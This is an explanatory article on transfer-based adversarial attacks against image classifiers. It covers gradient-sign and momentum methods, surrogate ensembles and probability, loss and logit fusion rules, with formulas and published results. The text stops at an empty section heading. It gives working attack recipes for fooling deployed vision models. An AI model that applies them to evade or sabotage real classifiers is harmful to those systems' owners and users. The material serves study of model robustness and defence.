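# Attacking ensembles of surrogate models to make adversarial examples transfer

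## Adversarial examples, surrogate models and transfer

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. The usual setting is image classification, where a neural network takes a photograph's pixel values and outputs a label. A person sees the same object in the altered photograph, perhaps with a little grain, but the network gives it a different label. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* and found such an image close to every picture they tried. In one demonstration, they altered randomly chosen photographs by amounts too small to notice, and AlexNet, then a well-known image classifier, labelled all of them "ostrich".

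Making these images is easiest with the model's parameters in hand, and outsiders seldom have them. They can, however, work on a model that they do have, a surrogate, and show the result to the model they want to fool, the victim. Often the victim makes a mistake too, in which case the example transfers. An attacker can also optimise one image against several surrogates at once, and those models together form a surrogate ensemble. (Defenders combine models as well, by averaging their outputs or putting them to a vote. That is a defending ensemble, and it is a different thing.)

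### Attacking a model one can inspect

An attacker with white-box access can read a model's parameters and compute its gradients, which measure how much each output would change if a given pixel changed slightly. An attacker with black-box access can do neither, but may still be able to send images to the victim model and see its outputs; each image sent is a query. An untargeted attack succeeds if the victim outputs any wrong label, which could be any of 999 if there are 1,000 possible labels. A targeted attack succeeds only if the victim outputs the one wrong label that the attacker chose in advance. The attack success rate is the share of adversarial examples that achieve the attacker's aim on the victim.

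The size of the change is usually limited by a perturbation budget, written ε (epsilon), which is the most that any single pixel value may change. On the usual scale from 0 to 255, typical budgets are 8 and 16, often written 8/255 and 16/255. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) uses budgets of 16 or less because viewers perceive such a change as small noise, if they perceive it at all. The per-pixel maximum is called the L∞ distance. Some attacks instead limit the overall length of the change (the L2 distance) or the number of altered pixels (L0).

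Inside the classifier, the last layer computes one raw score per class, the logits $z_1, \dots, z_k$. The softmax function turns them into probabilities that add up to one:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The cross-entropy loss for an image $x$ with label $y$ is $J(x, y) = -\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability the network gives the label. The loss is near zero when $p_y$ is near one, and it grows without limit as $p_y$ falls toward zero. Training lowers this loss by adjusting the weights while the images stay fixed, whereas an attacker adjusts the image and leaves the weights unchanged.

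Szegedy and colleagues did this with the general-purpose optimiser L-BFGS. For a target label $l$, they looked for a change $r$ that minimised $c|r| + J(x + r, l)$ while keeping every pixel in its legal range, and they searched over the constant $c$ until the network labelled the result $l$. The method worked, but it needed a computationally heavy optimisation for every image. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, found a method that needed much less computation while trying to explain why such small changes affect networks so much.

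Their explanation starts from a linear score, which is a weighted sum of the pixel values. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, each between 0 and 1. If every weight has size 0.001, with some positive and some negative, then moving each value by 8/255 (about 0.031) against the sign of its weight lowers the score by about 0.00003 per value, or 4.7 in total. If the score is the right class's lead over a single rival, in logits, and that lead was 2, the probability of the right class drops from 88% to 6%. Random moves of the same size would typically shift the score by about 0.012, because most of them cancel.

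In general the score moves by $\epsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average size of a weight and $n$ is the number of input values. The effect on the score therefore grows as images get larger, even though the budget per pixel stays the same.

A deep network is no linear score, but near a given image a straight-line approximation to its loss may be good enough. Write $g$ for the gradient of the loss with respect to the image. For a small change $\eta$,

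$$J(x + \eta, y) \approx J(x, y) + \sum_i g_i \eta_i .$$

Each pixel contributes its own term to the sum, so the attacker can maximise the terms one by one. With $|\eta_i| \le \epsilon$, the best choice for each is to go the full distance in the direction of the gradient's sign, which gives the fast gradient sign method:

$$x_{adv} = x + \epsilon \, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(x, y))$$

Computing the step requires one backward pass through the network. A targeted attack replaces $y$ with the target label and subtracts the step instead of adding it, to lower the loss for the target.

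For logistic regression, a linear classifier with two classes, the step is exactly the worst one possible. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and a budget of a quarter of the pixel range raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%. At the same budget, a non-linear network misclassified 89.4% of images from MNIST, a standard set of small grey images of handwritten digits.

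On photographs the single step runs into a limit. Kurakin and colleagues attacked Inception v3, a classifier for the 1,000 classes of the ImageNet collection, and found that even the smallest budgets halved its accuracy, while raising the budget as far as 32 did hardly any more harm. The slope at the original image is a poor guide to the loss some distance away. Their remedy was to take many small steps and compute the gradient afresh after each:

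$$x_{t+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\big\{ x_t + \alpha \, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(x_t, y)) \big\}$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size, and the clipping moves any pixel that is more than ε from its original value, or outside the legal range, to the nearest allowed value. With ε = 16, they took 20 steps of size 1. They also ran a targeted version that steers towards the class to which the network assigns the lowest probability, so that a dog might be classified as an aeroplane rather than as another breed of dog.

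### Examples that carry over to other models

Adversarial examples made on one network threaten a private model only if they also fool networks they were not made on. To test this, Szegedy and colleagues split the MNIST training images into two separate halves, trained two networks with different architectures on one half and a third network on the other, and made adversarial examples that always fooled one of the first two. The other network trained on the same half misread 26.2% of them. The network trained on the other half misread 5.9%, compared with 2.4% for random noise of about the same strength. When the researchers enlarged the perturbations by roughly 40% on average, that network's error rate rose to 43%, while noise of the enlarged size caused only 2.7% errors. The examples did transfer, but only weakly at the smallest perturbations, and the rate depended heavily on perturbation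 size.

Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial examples might be rare points scattered densely among ordinary images, much as rational numbers lie among the reals. Goodfellow and colleagues objected that this does not explain transfer, because it gives no reason for different networks to have their rare points in the same places. In their view, the direction of the change matters far more than the exact point, and any large enough change with a positive component along the gradient of the loss will fool the model. Models that learn the same task from similar data end up with similar weights, so a perturbation that lines up with one model's weights tends to line up with another's. They tested this by giving a purely linear classifier adversarial examples made on a deep network. When both models erred, they chose the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time. A third kind of model, which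 responds only near particular points in the input space, agreed with the deep network in 54.3% of such cases. These results fit the linear explanation, though Goodfellow and colleagues did not claim that it covers every shared mistake.

Later work has challenged the linearity explanation. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) followed the path from an image to its adversarial version and found that it crosses many of the regions within which a network is linear, so the network is not one linear function over that distance. *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (2020) gives another explanation, taken from work by Ilyas and colleagues, that images contain fragile patterns that do predict the label and that networks of every design learn to use them. *Security and Privacy for Artificial Intelligence* (2021) still described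 the fundamental reasons for transfer as poorly understood. There is direct evidence for the more modest claim that the gradients of separately trained models partly agree, and this claim does not depend on whether the linearity explanation is right.

That evidence comes from *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (Papernot, Jha and colleagues, 2016), in which the attacker knew nothing about the victim except the labels it returned. The attacker started with a small set of images, queried the victim for their labels and trained a substitute network on the results. The attacker then made new images by moving each old one in the direction to which the substitute's output was most sensitive, and queried the victim for their labels too. After six rounds, the attacker ran the one-step gradient-sign attack on the substitute. The victim, a digit classifier on MetaMind, an online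 service that trained models automatically, misclassified 84.24% of the resulting images. When the researchers started with 100 digits they had drawn on a laptop trackpad, the victim misclassified 78.72%. That substitute classified only 67% of ordinary digits correctly, so a surrogate evidently doesn't need to be very accurate for its adversarial examples to transfer.

Papernot and colleagues then compared the signs of the substitutes' gradients with those of a victim they had trained themselves. The signs matched far more often than they would by chance, mainly on the pixels in the middle of the image, where the digit is. The substitutes whose examples transferred less well also matched the victim's signs on fewer pixels.

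Similar attacks on models hosted by Amazon and Google reached 96.19% and 88.94% after 800 queries. These high figures come from models that the researchers had trained themselves on those platforms, again on MNIST, and from a perturbation budget of 0.3 of the pixel range, almost five times 16/255. A companion paper, *Transferability in Machine Learning* (Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow, 2016), showed that the victim and surrogate can be different kinds of model. A decision tree misclassified 87.42% of the digits altered to fool logistic regression. Neural networks were the most resistant to examples made on other kinds of model, with error rates between 0.82% and 38.27% depending on the source.

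### The trouble with a single surrogate

Training a substitute takes hundreds or thousands of queries, and the victim's owner may charge for them, limit them or notice them. Attackers who cannot query the victim at all must make the adversarial example on whatever public model does a similar job and hope it also fools the victim. Early tests of the obvious approach, using the strongest attack available, gave surprising results.

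Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, used one Inception v3 network as the surrogate to make adversarial versions of 1,000 ImageNet photographs, with a budget of 16. They tested these images on three held-out victims, models not used to make them. The victims were a second Inception v3 that differed only in its random starting weights and the order of its training images, an Inception v3 with a different activation function (ELU), and the newer Inception v4. The transfer columns below give the share of images that the victim misclassified, counting only images that the surrogate classified correctly before the attack and wrongly after it.

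| Attack on the surrogate | Surrogate's own error rate | Transfer to second Inception v3 | Transfer to Inception v3 with ELU | Transfer to Inception v4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 65% | 56% | 58% | 47% |
| Iterated, untargeted | 78% | 46% | 45% | 33% |
| Iterated, towards least likely class | 100% | 13% | 13% | 9% |

Attacks that did better on the surrogate produced examples that transferred less well. The pattern is clearest in the last row, where only 13% of the examples transferred even though any wrong label counted as a success on the victim. The victim may have misclassified some of those images even without the attack. But the attacks in the first and last rows differ in their aim as well as their number of steps, so the fair way to test the effect of iteration is to compare the first two rows.

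The gap there depends on which images are counted. Over all 1,000 images, including those that failed to fool the surrogate, the second Inception v3 misclassified 52% after the one-step attack and 51% after the iterated one. An Inception v3 misclassifies about 22% of clean photographs. By this count, iterating the attack did more damage to the surrogate but no more to the victim, even though the two models had the same architecture and training data.

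One possible reason, which Kurakin and colleagues suggested but did not test, is that iterated attacks overfit to the parameters of one network. The term comes from training, where a model overfits if it learns accidental patterns in its training data that do not hold elsewhere. The surrogate's gradient can be pictured as the sum of a part shared with other models for the same task and a part specific to this network, which results from its random start and training order. A single step uses some of both. Twenty steps, each corrected using the same network, can also exploit curvature in the loss that other models do not share. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018), a report on a contest held in 2017, similarly says that the one-step attack underfits the surrogate, while the plain iterated attack falls into poor local optima and overfits it.

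Taking fewer steps would limit the overfitting, but it would also weaken the attack. *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (2017), which smooths the steps by accumulating past gradients, suggests another solution by treating the adversarial example as a model being trained. The surrogates are then its training data, and transfer to an unseen victim is its generalisation. Using one surrogate is like fitting a model to a single data point, so adding surrogates should reduce overfitting, just as adding training data normally does.

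An attacker who cannot query the victim has little to go on besides surrogate models, and cannot tell which parts of one surrogate's gradient the victim shares. A second surrogate gives some indication. A perturbation that raises the loss of only one network probably exploits a quirk of that network, whereas one that fools several networks that other people trained separately more likely exploits something common to models for the task, and so is more likely to fool the victim too. This argument depends on how closely the surrogates resemble the victim, and three near-copies of one network would add little. Liu and colleagues used the idea in 2016. The team that won both attack tracks of the 2017 contest also attacked several models together, and *Enhancing Resilience of Deep Learning Networks by Means of Transferable Adversaries* (2020) reports that multi-step examples, which others had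 found to transfer badly, transferred rather easily when the attack ran on several models simultaneously.

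## The first experiment: attacking four networks to fool a fifth

In *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-Box Attacks*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) proposed attacking several surrogates at once and tested the idea on five publicly available ImageNet classifiers. Three of them, ResNet-50, ResNet-101 and ResNet-152, belong to one family and differ mainly in their number of layers. The other two, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet, each have a different architecture.

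The researchers held out one network as the victim, used the other four to make adversarial examples, and counted how many fooled the victim. They did this with each network in turn. They also made examples using each network alone, to see what the extra surrogates added, and later sent some of the images to Clarifai, a commercial service.

They used 100 photographs that all five networks classified correctly, so each percentage point in their results represents one photograph. For the targeted attacks, they chose each target label by hand so that it was far in meaning from the correct one. For example, the target for a picture of a viaduct was "window screen".

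They measured distortion as the root mean square deviation (RMSD), the square root of the average squared change over all pixel values on the 0–255 scale, and set no limit per pixel. A budget of 16/255 limits the change in each pixel value to 16, so an image made under it cannot have an RMSD above 16. All the images that transferred well in this experiment had a higher RMSD, so they exceeded that budget.

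The attack itself ran for 100 iterations of Adam, an optimiser that adapts its step size for each pixel. With one surrogate and a target label $y^*$, it lowered the cross-entropy loss for $y^*$. With four surrogates it lowered

$$-\log\Big(\tfrac{1}{4}\sum_{i=1}^{4} p^{(i)}_{y^*}(x)\Big),$$

where $p^{(i)}_{y^*}(x)$ is the probability that surrogate $i$ gives the target label. Averaging probabilities is only one of several ways to combine surrogates. At every iteration Liu and colleagues computed a separate Adam update on each surrogate and added the sum of the four to the image.

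### Results with and without a target

Very small perturbations hardly transferred. At an RMSD between 1.2 and 1.6, untargeted examples always fooled the network used to make them, but the other networks classified 84% to 100% of them correctly. Larger steps raised the RMSD to between 22 and 24, and accuracy on the other networks fell to between 5% and 39%, depending on the pair. Random noise of about the same strength left accuracy between 67% and 86%, so the distortion alone does not explain the errors.

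Attacking four surrogates together fooled the held-out victim more often than attacking one, and with less distortion. At an RMSD of about 17, the victim's accuracy was between 0% and 6%. The table gives the results for each victim. The single-surrogate columns show the range over the four other networks, and the targeted columns compare images with an RMSD of about 30 or 31.

| Held-out victim | Accuracy after untargeted attack, one surrogate | Accuracy after untargeted attack, four surrogates | Target label reached, one surrogate | Target label reached, four surrogates |
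|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 19–39% | 0% | 1–5% | 38% |
| ResNet-101 | 13–38% | 1% | 1–2% | 43% |
| ResNet-50 | 17–34% | 2% | 0–2% | 46% |
| VGG-16 | 19–21% | 6% | 1–2% | 24% |
| GoogLeNet | 5–18% | 5% | 0–1% | 11% |

Liu and colleagues write that single surrogates never brought a victim's accuracy below 12%, but their results table includes accuracies of 5%, 7% and 11%. Examples made on VGG-16 reduced GoogLeNet's accuracy to 5%, as did examples made on four surrogates together. Against GoogLeNet, the ensemble needed less distortion than the best single surrogate but was no more successful. An attacker without access to GoogLeNet, however, would not have known to pick VGG-16.

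Some later accounts overstate the untargeted result. Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, reprints the figures and describes them as showing that five substitute models give a 100% chance of fooling the target. The course notes *What are adversarial examples?* give the same two numbers. The experiment had five networks, but only four served as surrogates in any one test. Success against the held-out victim ranged from 94% to 100%, with any wrong label counted as a success.

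Using four surrogates instead of one makes a much larger difference when the attack has a target label. At an RMSD of about 23, every image made on one surrogate received its target label from that surrogate, but no other network gave the target label to more than 4% of them. With four surrogates, the fifth network gave the target label to between 11% and 46% of the images. Each surrogate now gave it to only 63% to 99% of them, because the average probability can stay high when just three of the four networks give the target label a high probability. As in the comparison by Kurakin and colleagues, the attack that did best on its own surrogate transferred worst.

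The held-out victims often ranked the target label highly even when they didn't rank it first. The target label was among the victim's five most probable labels for 86% to 88% of the images when the victim was a ResNet, 51% when it was VGG-16 and 32% when it was GoogLeNet. Attacks using a single surrogate never exceeded 10% by this measure at the same distortion.

Attacks using a single surrogate have improved since then. *On Success and Simplicity* attributes the poor reputation of targeted transfer mainly to the habit of stopping attacks after a few iterations. In *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2024), an attack with an added fine-tuning stage made examples using only DenseNet-121, and VGG-16 assigned the target label to 50.3% of them. Ensemble attacks have also improved. *Enhancing the Self-Universality for Transferable Targeted Attacks* (2022) repeated the held-out test with four networks,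 and one of its baseline attacks succeeded between 29.1% and 82.3% of the time, depending on the victim.

### Larger distortions and related networks

Extra distortion explains almost none of the gain from using four surrogates in the targeted test. The targeted images made on four surrogates had an RMSD of about 30, against 23 for the first set made on single surrogates. Liu and colleagues therefore ran the single-surrogate attack again with larger steps, which raised the RMSD to about 31, but the best result on another network rose only from 4% to 5%. In the untargeted test, extra distortion could not have helped, because the images made on four surrogates were less distorted than those made on one.

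The similarity between the ResNets is harder to rule out as an explanation. When a ResNet was the victim, the four surrogates included the other two ResNets, whereas VGG-16 and GoogLeNet had no similar network among their surrogates. The ResNets were also the easiest victims to fool into predicting a chosen label. In the untargeted tests with one surrogate, examples made on VGG-16 fooled the ResNets about as often as examples made on another ResNet. But in the targeted tests with one surrogate, the target label entered a ResNet's top five predictions for 5% to 11% of the images made on another ResNet, compared with 1% to 5% of those made on VGG-16 or GoogLeNet.

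Later studies found stronger family effects. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?*, compared 18 ImageNet models and found that most adversarial examples transferred only within the family they came from, except those made on VGG networks. Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, ran targeted attacks on several surrogate ensembles and counted an attack as successful if the target label was among the victim's top five predictions. An ensemble of three ResNets and a DenseNet had success rates of 50.4% on ResNet-152 and 28.1% on VGG-16. Replacing the largest ResNet with two VGG networks lowered the rate on ResNet-152 to 24.3% and raised the rate on VGG-16 to 62.2%.

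This resemblance probably explains part of the 38% to 46% success rates that Liu and colleagues report for ResNets. VGG-16 and GoogLeNet are cleaner tests. Attacks built on four surrogates succeeded against them 24% and 11% of the time, compared with at most 2% and 1% for any single surrogate. Eleven successes in 100 photographs are compatible with a true rate of about 6% to 19%, but even 6% is well above 1%. The surrogates used against these two networks were also fairly similar to one another, since three of the four were ResNets.

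### Nearly perpendicular gradients, similar boundaries

Goodfellow and colleagues had argued that attacks transfer because models for the same task have similar weights, and hence similar directions of attack. Liu and colleagues checked this on their five networks by measuring the angle between gradients at the original photographs. The cosine of the angle is 1 when two gradients point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. On average it was 0.03 or 0.04 for pairs of ResNets and 0.01 or 0.02 for every other pair.

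These values are tiny, though probably not zero. Two random directions in a space of 150,528 pixel values typically have a cosine of about 0.003, positive or negative. *Rethinking Model Ensemble in Transfer-based Adversarial Attacks* (2023) later reported an average cosine of 0.024 between surrogates and held-out victims under a momentum attack.

Liu and colleagues then looked at decision boundaries, the surfaces in the space of images where a network's label changes. They altered a photograph of an anemone fish by varying amounts in two perpendicular directions, VGG-16's gradient and a random direction, and recorded each network's label for every resulting image. The regions in which the five networks still recognised the fish had closely matching outlines, all narrower along VGG-16's gradient than along the random direction. VGG-16's region also had a small hole that the others lacked.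 Images inside the hole fool only VGG-16, which may be why the smallest perturbations transferred so badly.

Matching boundaries and perpendicular gradients are compatible because a gradient gives only the steepest direction at one point. Many other directions raise the loss too, less steeply. Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, worked out how many. Suppose $r_1, \dots, r_k$ are mutually perpendicular directions of length one, and each raises the loss at least $\alpha$ times as fast as the gradient $g$ does, so that $g \cdot r_i \ge \alpha \|g\|$. The squares of these products cannot add up to more than $\|g\|^2$, hence

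$$k\,\alpha^2 \le 1, \qquad k \le \frac{1}{\alpha^2}.$$

The largest whole number within this limit can be reached if the space has enough dimensions. For $\alpha = 0.1$ there are 100 such directions, and for $\alpha = 0.02$ there are 2,500. Two networks with perpendicular gradients can thus share many directions that harm both, but the attacker has to move further along them. The untargeted examples that transferred well from single surrogates had 15 to 19 times as much distortion as the slightly distorted ones that did not transfer well.

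Tramèr and colleagues looked for such directions in two networks trained on MNIST digits. They found an average of 44 perpendicular perturbations per image that fooled the first network, and 25 of those also fooled the second. In the direction of an attack, the first network's boundary, where its label changed, was on average 1.64 units from the image, and the second network's boundary was only 0.32 units from the first. Their attacks moved the image by 5 units, far enough to cross both.

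Wu and colleagues found that part of the disagreement between networks' gradients is fine-grained noise. They averaged a surrogate's gradient over many copies of an image with random noise added. The more copies they used, the higher the cosine between the averaged gradient and the victim's gradient. For one photograph, they split ResNet-34's gradient into this averaged direction and the remainder. A small move along either fooled ResNet-34. A small move along the averaged direction also fooled DenseNet-121, but even a large move along the remainder did not change DenseNet-121's label. Attacking four networks together should filter out noise in a similar way.

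Similar boundaries still don't fully explain transfer. The distance between two boundaries is the same from either side, yet transfer often works much better in one direction than the other. In tests by Wu and colleagues, an iterated attack on DenseNet-121 fooled VGG-13 in 58.7% of cases, while the reverse attack succeeded in 15.9%. *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* (2021) points out that an example transfers if one of the victim's boundaries separates it from the original image. The images the attacker reaches depend on the surrogate's gradients, so swapping the models changes the outcome. According to *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (2018), the size of the victim's gradients also matters, because a victim whose loss rises steeply can be fooled with a smaller perturbation.

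### Why one step could not reach a target

Liu and colleagues also tried targeted attacks that took a single step along the gradient or its sign. With four surrogates and an RMSD of about 31, no network, including the surrogates, gave the target label to more than 1% of the images.

The slice around the anemone fish suggests why. Each network produced between 9 and 21 of the 1,000 possible labels there. A one-step attack moves the image along a straight line, so if the target label does not occur on that line, a longer step will not help. An untargeted attack only has to leave the region of the right label, which a straight line soon does. An iterated attack can change direction between steps. Liu and colleagues plotted a second slice, in the direction of a targeted image made on every network except ResNet-101. The regions with the target label matched well across the four surrogates, and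 ResNet-101 had a much smaller region in nearly the same place.

They suggested a further reason, that the combined gradient of several networks is almost perpendicular to the gradient of each one. This is not true in general. If four perpendicular gradients have equal length, their sum has a cosine of $1/\sqrt{4} = 0.5$ with each, an angle of 60 degrees, so the step keeps half its effect on every surrogate. The sum is nearly perpendicular to one surrogate's gradient only when the others are much longer. The one-step targeted attack on a single network also reached the target in just 1% of cases on that same network, where no other gradients were involved.

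## Combining surrogates by probabilities, logits or losses

To attack several networks at once, an attacker has to combine their outputs into a single number to raise or lower, and the rule for combining them is called fusion. Liu and colleagues averaged the networks' probabilities, but an attacker can also average their logits or their losses. Each option needs one backward pass through every surrogate per step, so all three take about the same amount of computation. They differ in how much each surrogate influences the next step.

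*Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) reviews more than a hundred transfer attacks. It credits probability fusion to Liu and colleagues, and logit and loss fusion to *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, by Dong, Liao and colleagues. That paper also introduced the momentum attack, which the review uses by default when it tests ensemble attacks.

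### The three rules and their gradients

Number the surrogates from 1 to $K$ and give them weights $w_k$ that add up to one. Write $z^{(k)}_i$ and $p^{(k)}_i$ for surrogate $k$'s logit and probability for class $i$, and $t$ for the target label. A targeted attack lowers one of these three quantities:

$$L_{prob} = -\log \sum_k w_k\, p^{(k)}_t, \qquad L_{loss} = -\sum_k w_k \log p^{(k)}_t, \qquad L_{logit} = -\log q_t .$$

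When the attack averages logits, $q$ is the softmax of $\sum_k w_k z^{(k)}$. An untargeted attack replaces $t$ with the true label and raises the quantity instead of lowering it.

The gradients all build on the cross-entropy loss of a single surrogate, $J_k = -\log p^{(k)}_t$. Its derivative with respect to the logit of class $i$ is $p^{(k)}_i - 1$ for the target class and $p^{(k)}_i$ for any other class. The size of the error on the target, $1 - p^{(k)}_t$, therefore falls from near one to near zero as the surrogate's probability for the target rises.

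Loss fusion simply averages the surrogates' gradients:

$$\nabla L_{loss} = \sum_k w_k \nabla J_k .$$

Each $\nabla J_k$ shrinks as its surrogate assigns more probability to the target label, so the surrogates not yet fooled contribute most to the combined gradient.

For probability fusion, the chain rule gives $\nabla p^{(k)}_t = -p^{(k)}_t \nabla J_k$, and hence

$$\nabla L_{prob} = \sum_k r_k \nabla J_k, \qquad r_k = \frac{w_k\, p^{(k)}_t}{\sum_j w_j\, p^{(j)}_t} .$$

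The weight $r_k$ is surrogate $k$'s share of the total probability for the target. A surrogate that gives the target almost no probability therefore gets almost no weight, however large its own loss.

Logit fusion calculates the error once, from the averaged logits, and applies it to every surrogate:

$$\nabla L_{logit} = \sum_k w_k \Big( \sum_i q_i \nabla z^{(k)}_i - \nabla z^{(k)}_t \Big) .$$

A surrogate's weight in the fused gradient depends on the scale of its logits, not on how far the attack against it has progressed. If two networks always agree on the label but one has logits twice as large, that network's logits also change twice as fast when a pixel changes, so it contributes twice as much to the gradient.

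### Two surrogates that disagree

Suppose there are two classes and two surrogates with equal weights. Surrogate A gives the target class a probability of 0.9, and surrogate B gives it 0.01. The table shows how strongly each rule pushes up each surrogate's margin, which is the target's logit minus the other class's logit.

| Fusion rule | Push on A (target at 0.9) | Push on B (target at 0.01) |
|---|---|---|
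| Probabilities | 0.989 × 0.1 = 0.099 | 0.011 × 0.99 = 0.011 |
| Losses | 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 | 0.5 × 0.99 = 0.495 |
| Logits | 0.5 × 0.768 = 0.384 | 0.5 × 0.768 = 0.384 |

For the last row, the margins are 2.20 and −4.60. They average −1.20, which corresponds to a target probability of 0.232 and an error of 0.768.

Probability fusion pushes nine times as hard on A, which the attack has already fooled, as on B. If A's probability then rises to 0.99 while B's stays the same, the push on each model falls to about 0.01, and plain gradient descent nearly stops with B still not fooled. With loss fusion, the push on B would still be 0.495.

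This helps to explain why the targeted images that Liu and colleagues made did not fool every surrogate. They note that nothing in the objective directly supervises any individual network. VGG-16 gave the target label to 97% to 99% of the images whenever it was among the surrogates, whereas the rates for the other networks ranged from 63% to 90%. Probability fusion would produce such a gap by fooling one network early while the others lag behind. The explanation is probably incomplete, though, because Liu and colleagues ran Adam separately on each network, and Adam divides a gradient by a running estimate of its size, which enlarges gradients that have been consistently small.

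In an untargeted attack the same numbers apply to the true label, so the surrogate at 0.9 is the one that still classifies the image correctly. Probability fusion gives that surrogate most of the weight, while loss fusion gives ten times as much weight to the one that is already wrong. Loss fusion should therefore work better in targeted attacks and probability fusion in untargeted ones, and the experiments so far mostly fit that.

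### The momentum attack, step by step

Dong and colleagues wanted to keep the strength of an iterated attack without the overfitting that Kurakin and colleagues had seen. Their method, the momentum iterative fast gradient sign method or MI-FGSM, changes how gradients turn into steps. The attacker chooses a budget ε, a number of steps $T$ and a decay factor $\mu$, sets the step size $\alpha = \epsilon / T$, and starts from the original image with an accumulated gradient $g_0 = 0$. With several surrogates, each step goes as follows:

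1. Run the current image $x_t$ through every surrogate and average the logits.
2. Compute the cross-entropy loss $J$ of the averaged logits and its gradient with respect to the image.
3. Divide that gradient by the sum of its absolute values, because gradients vary a lot in size from step to step, and add it to the decayed total of the earlier ones:
$$g_{t+1} = \mu\, g_t + \frac{\nabla_x J(x_t, y)}{\lVert \nabla_x J(x_t, y) \rVert_1}$$
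4. Move every pixel by $\alpha$ in the direction of the total's sign:
$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \alpha\, \mathrm{sign}(g_{t+1})$$

Since $T$ steps of size $\epsilon/T$ cannot add up to more than ε, the image stays within the budget.

With $\mu = 0$ this is the plain iterated attack, and with $\mu = 1$ the total is the sum of all the scaled gradients so far. If one pixel's scaled gradients over four steps are 3, −1, 2 and −1 in some small unit, the plain attack moves the pixel up, down, up and down, returning it to where it began. With $\mu = 1$ the running totals are 3, 2, 4 and 3, so the pixel moves up at every step.

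Dong and colleagues first tested the momentum attack with Inception v3 as the only surrogate, a perturbation budget of 16 and ten steps for the iterated attacks. Inception v4 misclassified 28.2% of the images after a one-step attack, 22.8% after the plain iterated attack and 48.8% after the momentum attack. Both iterated attacks fooled Inception v3 every time. With more steps, the plain attack transferred less well, while the momentum attack transferred about as well as before. The momentum attack worked best with a decay factor of about 1.

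They offer two explanations. Steadier steps may carry the image past small pockets where only the surrogate errs, like the hole that Liu and colleagues found in VGG-16's region. Steadier steps also leave more pixels far from their original values, as in the four-step example, so momentum produces a larger total change under the same limit per pixel. The researchers concede that this larger change alone may help transfer. They also tested a version that limits the overall length of the change, and momentum still did better. But that limit is also only a maximum, and the plain attack still ends further below it because some of its steps cancel out.

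The momentum attack is now a baseline. Wang and colleagues made adversarial examples on ResNet-50 with a budget of 16/255 and tested them on other networks. VGG-16 misclassified 36.5% of the images from the plain iterated attack, 57.9% from the momentum attack, and 95.3% from the best of the newer attacks that change only how the gradient is calculated.

### The comparison on held-out networks

To compare the fusion rules, Dong and colleagues used 1,000 ImageNet photographs that every network in the study classified correctly. They took four ordinary networks, held out each in turn, and ran untargeted attacks on the other three with equal weights and a budget of 16. The table gives the share of images that the held-out victim misclassified after the momentum attack.

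| Held-out victim | Probabilities | Losses | Logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | 83.3% | 81.9% | 87.9% |
| Inception v4 | 77.4% | 72.5% | 81.2% |
| Inception-ResNet v2 | 73.9% | 70.8% | 76.5% |
| ResNet-152 | 67.0% | 65.2% | 69.6% |

Logit fusion also came first on every held-out victim with the one-step attack and with the plain iterated attack, where its lead over probabilities was between 2.5 and 9.4 points. A gap of 2.6 points on 1,000 images could be chance, but logit fusion won all 12 comparisons. On the surrogates themselves, it was not quite as consistent as the paper claims. With ResNet-152 held out, probability fusion was ahead by 0.2 or 0.3 points in both iterated attacks.

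Fusing probabilities beat fusing losses in 11 of the 12 held-out comparisons, as the role swap predicts for untargeted attacks. The formulas also fit the one-step results. When every surrogate gives the true label a probability near one, as on a clean image, probability fusion and loss fusion both weight a surrogate by roughly $1 - p_y$. The most confident networks therefore have little influence under either method, while all networks have influence under logit fusion. In the one-step attack, probabilities and losses were within 0.6 points of each other on every victim, and logits were 1.3 to 3.4 points above probabilities.

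Dong and colleagues' own explanation is that logits capture logarithmic relations between the probabilities and so reveal finer detail. That doesn't separate logits from losses, since loss fusion averages logarithms as well. The algebra points to a different distinction. A logit is the logarithm of a probability plus a constant that is the same for all classes, which gives

$$L_{logit} = L_{loss} + \log \sum_i \prod_k \big(p^{(k)}_i\big)^{w_k} .$$

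The sum over classes equals one when all the surrogates give the same probabilities, and it is smaller when they differ, which makes its logarithm negative. An untargeted attack that raises $L_{logit}$ therefore gains less when the surrogates make different mistakes. Suppose two surrogates each give the true label 1%, but one gives 98% to "dog" and 1% to "fox", while the other does the reverse. The loss is 4.6 under loss fusion, the same as if both had given 98% to "dog", but only 3.0 under logit fusion. A mistake that the surrogates share may be more likely to recur in the victim, though the experiment did not test that.

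The researchers then tested three networks trained with ensemble adversarial training, which adds adversarial examples made on other networks to the training data. They held out each of the three in turn and attacked the remaining six networks with logit fusion and 20 steps. The momentum attack fooled the held-out networks with 37.6%, 40.3% and 23.3% of the images, at least twice the rates of the plain iterated attack. The researchers conclude that such training cannot defend effectively, but most of these images failed, and the surrogates always included the other two networks trained this way. Limiting the overall length of the change to an RMSD of 16, instead of limiting each pixel, raised the rates to between 56.4% and 66.5%.

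Targeted attacks remained hard even with the perturbation budget tripled to 48. The momentum attack produced the target label on 11.4% to 17.6% of the images when the victim was an ordinary network, and on less than 1% when the victim was adversarially trained.

### The 2017 competition

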